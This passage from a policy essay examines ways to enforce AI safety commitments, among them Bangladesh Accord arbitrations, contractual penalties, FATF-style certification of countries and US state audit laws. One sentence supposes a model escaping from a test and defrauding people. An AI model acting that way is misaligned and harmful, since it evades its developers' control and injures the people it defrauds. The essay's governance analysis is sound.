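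But those repairs would use up 39% of the factory's annual profit, and an owner who can't borrow may be unable to pay, however serious the threat. The accord therefore required brands to agree on prices that made safe buildings affordable. A brand could instead lend the money, invest in the factory or pay for the repairs directly. The council's procedure pauses escalation while a factory's request for financial help is unresolved. Owners could use such requests to stall, although the accord's staff check whether they have submitted their accounts and finished the cheap and urgent repairs.

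The duty doesn't seem to have raised prices in general. Anner found that the price of trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% in the years after Rana Plaza, and blamed pressure from the brands.

### The unions' two cases

On 8 July and 11 October 2016, IndustriALL and UNI filed cases against two brands. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed to terms that would let the factories pay for the repairs. The same three arbitrators heard both cases, with administrative support from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague.

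The contract didn't specify where arbitration would take place, which country's law applied, or who would choose the third arbitrator if the parties couldn't agree. The parties settled most of this themselves, but the brands argued for Bangladeshi law and the unions for Dutch law, and the cases ended before the arbitrators had to decide. The accord's drafters fixed these gaps in 2018. An AI body could avoid the same delay by copying the 2018 clause.

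The brands also wanted to keep the existence of the cases secret, while the unions wanted to publish almost everything. The arbitrators decided to make the cases public but hide the brands' names.

Both brands settled. The unions gave no figure for the first settlement, in December 2017, but said it would provide "substantial funds" for repairs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Settlement agreement reached with one fashion brand in arbitration case* (2017). In January 2018 the second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Of this, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 went to a union fund. The repair money averaged at most about $13,300 per factory, too little to rebuild one, though IndustriALL called the settlement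 one of the largest payments a brand had ever made for safety in its supply chain.

The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). They had not ruled on whether the brands broke the contract, so no court had to enforce anything. The cases show that a credible threat of arbitration can make a company pay. The cases also depended on free legal work by the law firm Covington & Burling, IndustriALL reported. An AI body would need a budget for lawyers, because the companies it faced would have one.

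### What replaced the accord

Some factory owners challenged the programme in court, and the government threatened to shut it down. In 2019 the accord's committee agreed to hand over its work in Bangladesh to the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions each have a third of the seats on the council's board. Decisions need the consent of all three, so the industry under inspection can block any board decision.

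Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo written with two other labour rights groups, argues that this has weakened enforcement. The council took 24 factories to the final stage in 2021, but only 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. The council also introduced an extra grace period for factories that show "willingness/cooperativeness".

Export records are stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the fall in terminations, which could mean that factories had become safer. Of the 57 factories terminated under the council, at least 44 were still shipping goods more than 60 days later, and at least 13 of those were supplying brands that had signed the accord. The owners' associations had promised to withdraw terminated factories' customs paperwork within four weeks, but they took more than 13 months on average. Asking a trade association to carry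 out penalties against its own members was probably a mistake.

The accord continues as the International Accord, which also covers Pakistan. By September 2026, a record 300 brands had signed, and they were buying from over 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers, according to the International Accord (2026). The accord's staff check that brands keep their promises, while the council's engineers inspect the Bangladeshi factories.

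It is unclear how many hazards remain. IndustriALL has published a repair rate of 92% and another, in April 2026, of 81%. The figures probably cover different sets of inspections, since the April rate was published with a smaller inspection total. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) page includes an April statement that hundreds of Bangladeshi factories had not finished their repairs. The current Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a new one.

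### When a court must enforce an award

The accord's arbitration clause, like AIRA's, relies on the New York Convention, which requires national courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. The courts don't rehear the case, so they can't refuse enforcement merely because they think the arbitrators misread the contract or got the facts wrong.

It can refuse on a short list of grounds. Most concern fair procedure, such as whether the company received proper notice, but three others matter more for a fine against an AI company.

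Arbitrators have power over a company only if it consented, normally in writing. If a small subsidiary of Company A signs, an award may not reach the parent company that holds the money, so the audit body should insist on the parent's signature. Commercial pressure doesn't usually invalidate consent, so a company that signs because a big customer demanded it is still bound. But if a company has no real choice, the arbitration may have to meet a higher standard of fairness. The European Court of Human Rights ruled this way in 2018 in the case of a speed skater who had to accept sports arbitration to compete.

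**Some matters cannot be arbitrated.** Each country reserves some for its own courts or officials. Arbitrators can't convict anyone of a crime, for example, and China's arbitration law excludes disputes that the law assigns to administrative authorities. Company A might argue that AI safety belongs to regulators. The audit body could reply that the arbitrators decided only whether Company A had kept a promise. That reply would have some support in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that arbitrators could decide antitrust claims in an international dispute, even though antitrust law protects the public.

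The United States and China also apply the convention only to commercial relationships. A contract under which Company A pays for audits and may advertise a certificate would look more commercial than a pledge to protect humanity.

A court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. American courts interpret this exception narrowly and ask whether enforcement would violate the country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". A president's dislike of global oversight probably wouldn't be enough, but a court would have a good reason to refuse if Congress banned payments to the audit body. A contract can therefore work without the home government's help, but probably not if the government actively opposes it.

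### A promised payment and a public fine

If a company promised in advance to pay a sum for breaking the rules, an arbitration award can probably turn that sum into a debt that foreign courts must collect. An award can't do this for a true regulatory fine.

| | Public fine | Agreed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the duty comes from | A statute | A contract the company signed |
| Who can demand it | A public authority | The other party to the contract |
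| Main purpose | To punish a breach of the law | To protect an interest that both sides recognised |
| Who decides a dispute | The state's courts | Arbitrators |
| Enforcement abroad | Courts usually refuse without a special treaty | Courts usually enforce the award under the convention |

The 2013 accord is a good precedent for making a company pay for repairs, but not for fining it. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013), published on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog two days after the collapse, argued that courts in a brand's home country could enforce awards under an earlier draft of the deal. But that argument concerned duties such as funding the programme. The final accord contained no penalty provisions, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)*.

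Many legal systems also limit penalties in contracts, so calling a fine an "agreed payment" doesn't guarantee that a court will enforce it. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for staying too long in a car park, although the operator had lost no money from it, because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free and the charge wasn't out of all proportion to that interest. American courts are generally stricter and want the sum to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. Dutch law accepts contractual penalties but lets a judge reduce a clearly unfair one.

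These differences matter because an audit body loses little money when Company A's test machine goes online. A $5 million payment would be hard to justify as compensation under American law but easier under Dutch law, which governs the International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023). An AI contract could also be governed by Dutch law. If arbitrators in The Hague upheld the payment, a court in California normally wouldn't reconsider whether it was too high.

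Very large payments would still be risky, because arbitrators might well reduce them. If a company stood to gain €1 billion from a breach and had a 50% chance of having to pay, deterring it would take a payment of more than €2 billion. A contract could instead require the company to pay for new tests, repair its systems and compensate anyone its model had harmed, which would look much more like ordinary damages.

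### Company A refuses to pay

Suppose Company A has signed, the executive body rules that its machine was online in March, and the company refuses to pay the agreed $5 million. The body can't ask a California court to enforce its ruling under the convention, because a ruling made by one party to the contract isn't an arbitration award.

The body must first bring a claim before independent arbitrators, who should be able to examine the facts afresh. If Company A ignores the case, the arbitrators can still decide it, as long as the company had notice and a fair chance to respond. The body then has three years to ask an American court to confirm the award. Once the court confirms it, the body can pursue Company A's bank accounts like any other creditor. It can also seek enforcement in any other member country where the company has assets.

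This could easily take two years. A deposit would be quicker. Company A could place $20 million with a bank when it joined, and the bank would pay the audit body as soon as the arbitrators ruled. The company would then have to top up the deposit or lose its certificate.

If Company A leaves the scheme after the breach, it still owes the money. An arbitration clause normally survives the end of the contract, so the company can't escape a pending case by leaving. But the body can't audit what the company does after it has lawfully left, and a court is far less likely to force access to a data centre than to order a payment.

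The International Accord (2021) let a brand end its duties in Bangladesh early only if it stopped buying there completely. An AI contract could similarly run for five years and release a developer early only if the developer stopped training frontier models. A developer that shut out the auditors while still bound by the contract would owe a further agreed payment.

However, companies can decline to sign again when an accord's fixed term ends. By March 2018, two months before the first accord expired, only about 55% of its members had committed to the next one, although those members bought from 79% of the factories. More than 190 eventually signed. In Pakistan, four brands, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they wouldn't sign the agreement that took effect in January 2026, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*.

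### Who would make AI companies sign?

The accord's history supports the objection that companies accept binding audits only under pressure. Unions and campaigners had a draft agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse, but most brands signed only after the deaths there, when a campaign targeted first H&M and then its competitors. Scott Nova, who ran a labour rights group, told the US Senate that the Marine Corps required companies making Marine-branded clothes in Bangladesh to join. The Daily Star's *Renewed calls for major brands to sign Accord* reports that campaigners later warned companies outside the accord they could face lawsuits under Germany's supply chain law.

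Governments could follow the Marines' example by buying AI only from developers that had signed, and so could banks, hospitals and insurers. If such customers provided 30% of Company A's €50 billion turnover, not signing would put €15 billion a year at risk, ten times the maximum EU fine.

Cloud providers would have even more leverage, since a developer can't run its models without computers. But several of the largest have invested billions in AI developers, so they might be as reluctant to enforce a ruling as the Bangladeshi owners' associations were.

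Customers would also find it harder to drop an AI developer than clothing brands find it to drop a factory. A brand with hundreds of suppliers can move an order, but a hospital that has built one company's model into its records system may have only a handful of alternatives, none easy to switch to. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among customers to stop buying from a company can be an illegal boycott. Governments might need to exempt the scheme.

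Someone must also be willing to bring cases. Brands have little reason to sue one another, and in Bangladesh the unions brought the cases. An AI contract could give the same right to organisations representing developers' employees, or to companies that a model has harmed, such as Hugging Face.

Because the accord depends on consent, it also misses factories that signatory brands have no power to pressure. In 2025, a fire in Dhaka's Mirpur district killed at least 16 people at a garment factory and chemical warehouse where exits were locked. As far as the International Accord knew, no signatory brand had listed either site as a supplier, so its engineers had no reason to go there. A similar agreement for AI would miss any developer that sells nothing to signatory customers.

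## Certifying countries instead of companies

An audit body that relies on contracts has to persuade developers to sign one at a time. It could instead certify countries by ruling on whether each one regulates its AI companies properly. Other countries would then restrict trade with those that fail. A company would not have to sign anything, but it could lose its foreign customers if its home government failed certification.

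In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) rather than companies. They leave out military AI because they expect arms control to take much longer.

### What a country would have to do

The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch standards built on three kinds of licence, with example thresholds.

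- **Models.** A developer would need a licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would tell its national regulator about the data, methods and hardware in advance, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks.
- **Companies.** A developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power would need a licence for the company too. It would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
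- **Data centres.** Any site with more than 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence, and its operator couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so very different policies can use the same threshold. The data-centre licence is probably the most useful of the three, because Company A could avoid the other two only by finding an operator willing to risk its own business.

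If Company A's test machine went online in March, its national regulator would read the logs and decide on a fine. The IAIO would later check whether the regulator had noticed the connection, how it responded, and whether it usually handled such cases well. The country could keep its certificate even though Company A had broken the rules, but could lose it if the regulator kept ignoring breaches. Careful developers there would then lose their foreign customers along with Company A.

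Small countries may not be able to afford a regulator that understands frontier models. The IAIO could monitor companies on their behalf, while their governments kept the power to punish the companies.

Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO would be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership that includes companies, and whether it would reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI. They also don't specify how the board would vote to withdraw a certificate, or whether the country could appeal. This is a serious gap, because withdrawal could shut a whole industry out of foreign markets.

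### Import bans and withheld chips

The IAIO would leave penalties to its members, which would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

The IAIO could make such laws a condition of certification. States usually hope others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that a regime this strict would be harder to launch and could collapse if a key market left. For example, if the European Union quit, every remaining member would have to stop buying European AI, change the rules or quit as well.

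World trade law would probably allow the restrictions. It lets states limit trade to protect life and health or their essential security, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. An international certificate would help a state show that it was applying the same standard to everyone.

Tracing AI through a supply chain would be much harder. Suppose a car maker has 50 suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of having used uncertified AI. The chance that the car is free of it is only 8% (0.95⁵⁰). A strict ban would therefore block most cars at the border, or more likely customs officers would stop enforcing it. A narrower ban on AI services and products that contain an AI model would miss some uses but be much easier to apply.

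### How the Financial Action Task Force judges a country

The closest precedent for publicly listing countries is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. Its members write the standards, evaluate one another and decide together which countries to list. It therefore has no separate assembly, and no outside court hears appeals.

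Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describe how an evaluation runs.

1. FATF's staff set the timetable at least six months before the visit and pick a team of about five experts from other countries. The team includes at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement.
2. The country sends its laws, data and other evidence.
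3. The team visits for about ten working days.
4. The team drafts a report and discusses it with the country and with outside reviewers. This takes at least 27 weeks.
5. The members debate the report at a plenary meeting, which has the final say over its wording.

The evaluators check a country's laws against FATF's 40 recommendations and separately judge whether the system works, using 11 desired outcomes. They do the second check because a country can pass a strict law and never investigate anybody.

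Three times a year, FATF publishes its lists of countries with serious weaknesses. A country on the "grey" list has agreed to an action plan with deadlines, according to FATF (2026). Monaco joined the list in June 2024 and had substantially completed its plan by October 2026, as NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reported. FATF removed it on 30 October, after 28 months. At the same meeting, FATF warned Vietnam that it would consider "next steps" unless the country made tangible improvements by the next one, according to Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* page. (Finanssivalvonta is Finland's financial regulator.)

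The "black" list is for countries that haven't done enough and aren't cooperating. It currently consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but asks only for extra checks on business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

### Why banks react without an order

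Grey-listing doesn't prohibit any transactions. The US Treasury tells American banks only that they should consider FATF's position when they review their policies.

Lagarda and Verastegui explain that banks' automated systems sort countries by risk, and that banks typically update the categories when FATF publishes a new list. A payment that used to go through automatically may then wait for an employee to check it. If a bank earns $20 from a payment and a manual check costs $50, it loses money once more than 40% of payments need checking. It may then drop its customers in the country, including those who have done nothing wrong. FATF advises against cutting off whole classes of customers, but banks have to pay for the checks themselves.

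Banks take extra care with business from grey-listed countries because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money. A hospital that buys an AI model from a badly regulated country faces no comparable risk. An AI grey list might therefore have little effect on buyers unless governments made them partly liable for harm the models caused, or insurers charged them more.

### How much grey-listing costs

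*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimated the effect using data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. FATF had grey-listed 28 of the 81.

The weaknesses that get a country grey-listed may also drive investors away, so comparing investment before and after listing could mislead. To control for other causes, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidate variables, built from interest rates, exchange rates, credit ratings and similar data. They narrowed these down with lasso, a machine-learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicted capital inflows and again to find what predicted grey-listing, because a variable that influences both is unlikely to be missed twice. They then estimated the effect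 of listing while controlling for every variable that either run had selected.

They found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%) over the period from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would lose about $1.9 billion in inflows in each of those quarters.

This seems too large for a list that prohibits nothing. Kida and Paetzold's comparison shows that only a quarter of emerging and developing countries suffered a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimated fall also depends on the period used, and is 4.8% of GDP with one quarter on either side of the listing and 8.2% with four. Quarters near a listing made up only about 0.7% of the data, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result.

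Lagarda and Verastegui used similar methods on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found a much smaller effect. Inflows of bank money and capital fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same $100 billion economy. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The data cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have moved to informal transfers or cryptocurrencies.

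Other researchers doubt that listing has any general effect. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks and investors enforce FATF's standards by restricting money to listed countries, and found a fall of about 15% in bank inflows. That estimate included only ten listed countries because of gaps in the data. When political scientists reran the analysis with 2,680 observations instead of 656, the estimated fall shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no reduction in foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid. Banks already have many competing lists and can buy detailed information about individual customers, so they may get little new information from FATF's lists.

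The evidence fits a moderate effect on some countries better than a large effect on all of them. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. They also acknowledge that results in this field depend on which countries researchers include and how they define a listing.

Governments may change their laws because they expect a listing to hurt them, even if it wouldn't. The same fear could make an AI list effective at first. But the governments that matter most for AI have plenty of economists who can check whether the fear is justified.

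### Aviation audits and American ratings

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control. It publishes the results but can't ground planes. When a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious safety concern, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

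National regulators impose the penalties. Trager and colleagues explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a country's aviation authority meets ICAO's standards, and can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States if it doesn't. Because the FAA assesses the authority and not each airline, a careful airline can be penalized for having a weak regulator. The penalty can also be milder than a ban. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing US flights but couldn't add new ones until the rating was restored in 2023.

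The European Union already makes its own list of high-risk countries for money laundering, as the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* page explains. It could do the same for AI without waiting for a global vote. Separate ratings are quicker, and they let a government use secret information it wouldn't share with an international body. But Trager and colleagues warn that such ratings could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable. A government with a large market could also lower a country's rating during an unrelated trade dispute.

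Trager and colleagues point to aviation as a success. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain a lot of that improvement. Airlines are also unusually easy to exclude, since a plane has to land somewhere and another airline can usually take over the route. Excluding an AI developer would be harder, because it can deliver a model over the internet and its customers may have no good alternative.

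### When the offender is the main supplier

The United States and China are home to most leading developers, so a ban on AI from either would also hurt the countries that imposed it. Suppose customers get €2 of benefit, beyond the price, from every €1 they spend on AI. They would lose little of that benefit under a ban on an uncertified country that sells little AI, nearly all of which rivals could replace, but much more under a ban on the main supplier.

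| | Small supplier | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI sales to IAIO members | €1 billion | €200 billion |
| Share that rivals could replace | 95% | 40% |
| Benefit that members' customers lose | €0.1 billion | €240 billion |
| Loss to customers per €1 of lost sales | €0.10 | €1.20 |

In the second case, the ban costs the members' own customers more than it costs the offender in lost sales. The offender's government can make the same calculation, and would probably expect the members to give in first. The numbers are invented, but the same problem would arise whenever the main supplier was hard to replace. Excluding the United States would also make everyone else more dependent on Chinese models, and excluding China would make them more dependent on American ones.

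Withholding chips wouldn't solve this either. Like the export ban in Belfield's plan, it would do little to deter the United States or China.

FATF hasn't had to face this problem because it has never listed the United States. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, found that the US was among the top five sources of illicit money flow risk for Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia. Afronomicslaw, a site about international economic law and Africa, criticises FATF for not listing Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan either, although all four are major suppliers of financial secrecy. A country can offer a lot of secrecy and still do well on FATF's tests, so these omissions don't prove favouritism. But an IAIO run mainly by the leading AI countries would face the same suspicion, which would be harder to answer if those countries never lost a certificate.

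The threat would work better against a country that tried to attract developers with weak rules. If Company A moved its training there to escape a strict regulator at home, it could lose most of its customers and its supply of new chips. This would help because governments may otherwise weaken their own rules for fear that companies will leave. But the United States and the other large markets would have to belong to the scheme, which looks unlikely while the White House opposes global oversight of AI.

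Members could use smaller penalties against a country that is a main supplier of AI. They might stop buying its AI for government use, or bar it from hospitals and power grids until the country's regulator improved. A limited ban would harm members much less than a full one, so the supplier would have more reason to believe they would keep it in place.

### Why governments might prefer it

Under this model, governments would keep control of their own companies. Foreign inspectors wouldn't enter Company A's offices or read its code, though they might under a treaty agency that inspects companies directly. Trager and colleagues call the national regulator a "firewall" between the developer's secrets and the international body. They expect leading states to resist any regime that could reveal how their best models work.

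Countries could also choose how to meet the standards, for example by creating a single AI regulator or dividing the work among existing agencies. The scheme wouldn't necessarily need a treaty, because each member could restrict trade under its own law.

The firewall would also keep evidence from the IAIO. If Company A misled its regulator, the IAIO might see only an orderly file with a wrong conclusion. If the regulator was protecting Company A, the file itself might be misleading. The IAIO would need to know something about the latest methods to keep its standards current. Trager and colleagues suggest states could brief a few trusted officials in private, as intelligence services do at the IAEA, but expect some states to withhold useful information anyway.

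### Passing on paper

The share of countries that comply with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to figures that Trager and colleagues cite. They add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. A government can learn what evaluators look for, hire consultants and pass the right laws without catching many criminals. According to Lagarda and Verastegui's summary, Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still damage their economies.

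FATF has tried to correct this. It says its new round of evaluations gives more weight to results (FATF, 2025). It adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025.

AI regulators would be hard to judge by their results. If a regulator has never fined a developer, its companies might be complying with the rules, or it might not be checking. Counting fines would reward regulators for punishing trivial mistakes.

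The IAIO could learn more by re-examining closed cases. Suppose a regulator closed 40 cases without action and should have acted in eight of them. If the IAIO picked ten at random, it would have a 92% chance of including at least one of the eight. If the regulator was wrong in only two cases, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 44%. The auditors would need the original logs, not just the regulator's summary, to recognise a mistake. A government could let them read the logs on its own premises, which would weaken the firewall but probably not by much.

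The IAIO would also have to review countries often. FATF's current round of country evaluations will take nearly six years, and a country's AI regulator could lose its best staff or its political support within months of a good report. The IAIO could review a sample of each country's cases every year and do full evaluations only where the sample turned up problems.

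## Private auditors and safe harbours in the United States

The IAIO would check governments, which would check companies. American lawmakers and researchers mostly favour a different arrangement, in which private auditors examine companies and a public body licenses and supervises the auditors. The government then needs fewer technical experts of its own, but the auditors may depend on fees from the companies they examine. Some of the American proposals also reward companies that pass an audit, usually with protection from lawsuits.

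### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page safety agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", The News International reported in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

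The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
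| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so each company may write the rules for its own audit. If Company A's standard let a test machine go online for software updates, an auditor could confirm that the company had followed the standard without assessing whether the standard was adequate.

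Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the audits but wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That change would probably matter more than any of the deadlines, because a company can ignore a finding that nobody else has read. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board could perhaps receive the auditors' reports.

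David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that other laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. But breaking a public promise can also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. It could easily bring a case against a developer that advertised an audit it never commissioned.

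The administration may have informal leverage too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, a company might keep its promises in order to stay on good terms with the White House, but it couldn't know how much a good audit would help.

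### Compulsory audits in Illinois, voluntary ones in California

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

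From 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. Within 30 days, the company must send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency agency and publish a redacted copy. The company still writes many of the rules itself, because the law requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it.

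Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by suing the company. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an annual audit cost $5 million, a company that skipped ten might pay $28 million in penalties and save $50 million. The attorney general could perhaps add penalties for the missing reports, and few large companies would want to defy a state openly, but $3 million is about half an hour of sales for Company A.

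California chose a voluntary system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. These auditors can charge the companies they examine market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also decide how to suspend auditors for problems such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

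A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

| Law | Takes effect | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
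| California SB 813 | January 2027, criteria due by 2028 | Voluntary | None for skipping an audit |

SB 813 offers companies only a small reward for being audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can consider the audit and still decide against the company. The first version of the bill, in 2025, would have given certified developers a legal defence against injury claims.

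There is no federal equivalent yet. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* is a discussion draft, released for comment, and creates no duties. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to require yearly audits and to override state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, would certify outside assessors and test the most capable models before release. It couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

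OpenAI also says that liability rules shouldn't provide "blanket safe harbors". The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower ones.

### Dean Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest case for offering legal protection in exchange for audits. At the time, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). He later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

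Under American tort law, people can sue whoever wrongfully caused them injury or loss. If a criminal used Company A's model to write malware and rob a bank, the bank might sue Company A. Ball thinks this is a poor way to govern AI development because judges and juries without technical expertise would set the standards, one case at a time. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if someone else was more to blame.

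His alternative works as follows.

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private regulators that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses a regulator, which sets safety standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. A certified developer is protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The regulator can withdraw the protection if the developer doesn't comply. The protection also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
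5. The commission audits the regulators and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring breaches.

Each private regulator would write rules, audit companies and decide whether they comply, so this design largely gives up the separation between an assembly and an executive body. Ball relies on the commission and competition between regulators to prevent abuse. He doesn't describe an appeal for a developer that loses its certificate, though the developer could presumably apply to a different regulator.

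The protection covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from a test and defrauded people, its developer would remain liable. Hugging Face could therefore sue OpenAI over the July attack even if OpenAI had been certified. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply.

Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity, whose suppliers generally aren't liable when a customer uses them to commit a crime. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone company can't do much about a lying caller, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for suspicious use. Ball would answer that the private regulator can require those safeguards before anyone is hurt.

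The objection that victims would lose out is harder to answer. Ball points out that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. But that programme pays victims from a fund, and Ball proposes no such fund. The robbed bank could sue only the criminal, who may be abroad or have no money. A levy on certified developers could pay for a similar fund.

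### What the protection is worth

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone uses Company A's model to cause $5 billion of damage, and a 40% chance that a court would then make Company A pay. Its expected cost is $40 million a year (0.02 × 0.4 × $5 billion). If smaller lawsuits cost it another $60 million a year, full protection is worth $100 million a year. That is five times the $20 million that joining AIRA cost in the earlier example, so Company A would want to join even without pressure from customers or governments.

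More generally, the protection is worth

(1 − r) × L

where L is the expected yearly cost of lawsuits without it and r is the chance that the protection fails when the company needs it.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of lawsuits (L) | $100 million | $300 million |
| Chance that the protection fails (r) | 5% | 50% |
| Value of the protection | $95 million | $150 million |

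The careless company has more to gain from joining than the careful one, whereas under AIRA it had less reason to join. If joining costs $20 million, the careless company will stay out only if r is above 93%. This is an advantage if the audits are strict, because they will reach the companies that most need them, but if the audits are lax, the most dangerous companies will get the most valuable protection.

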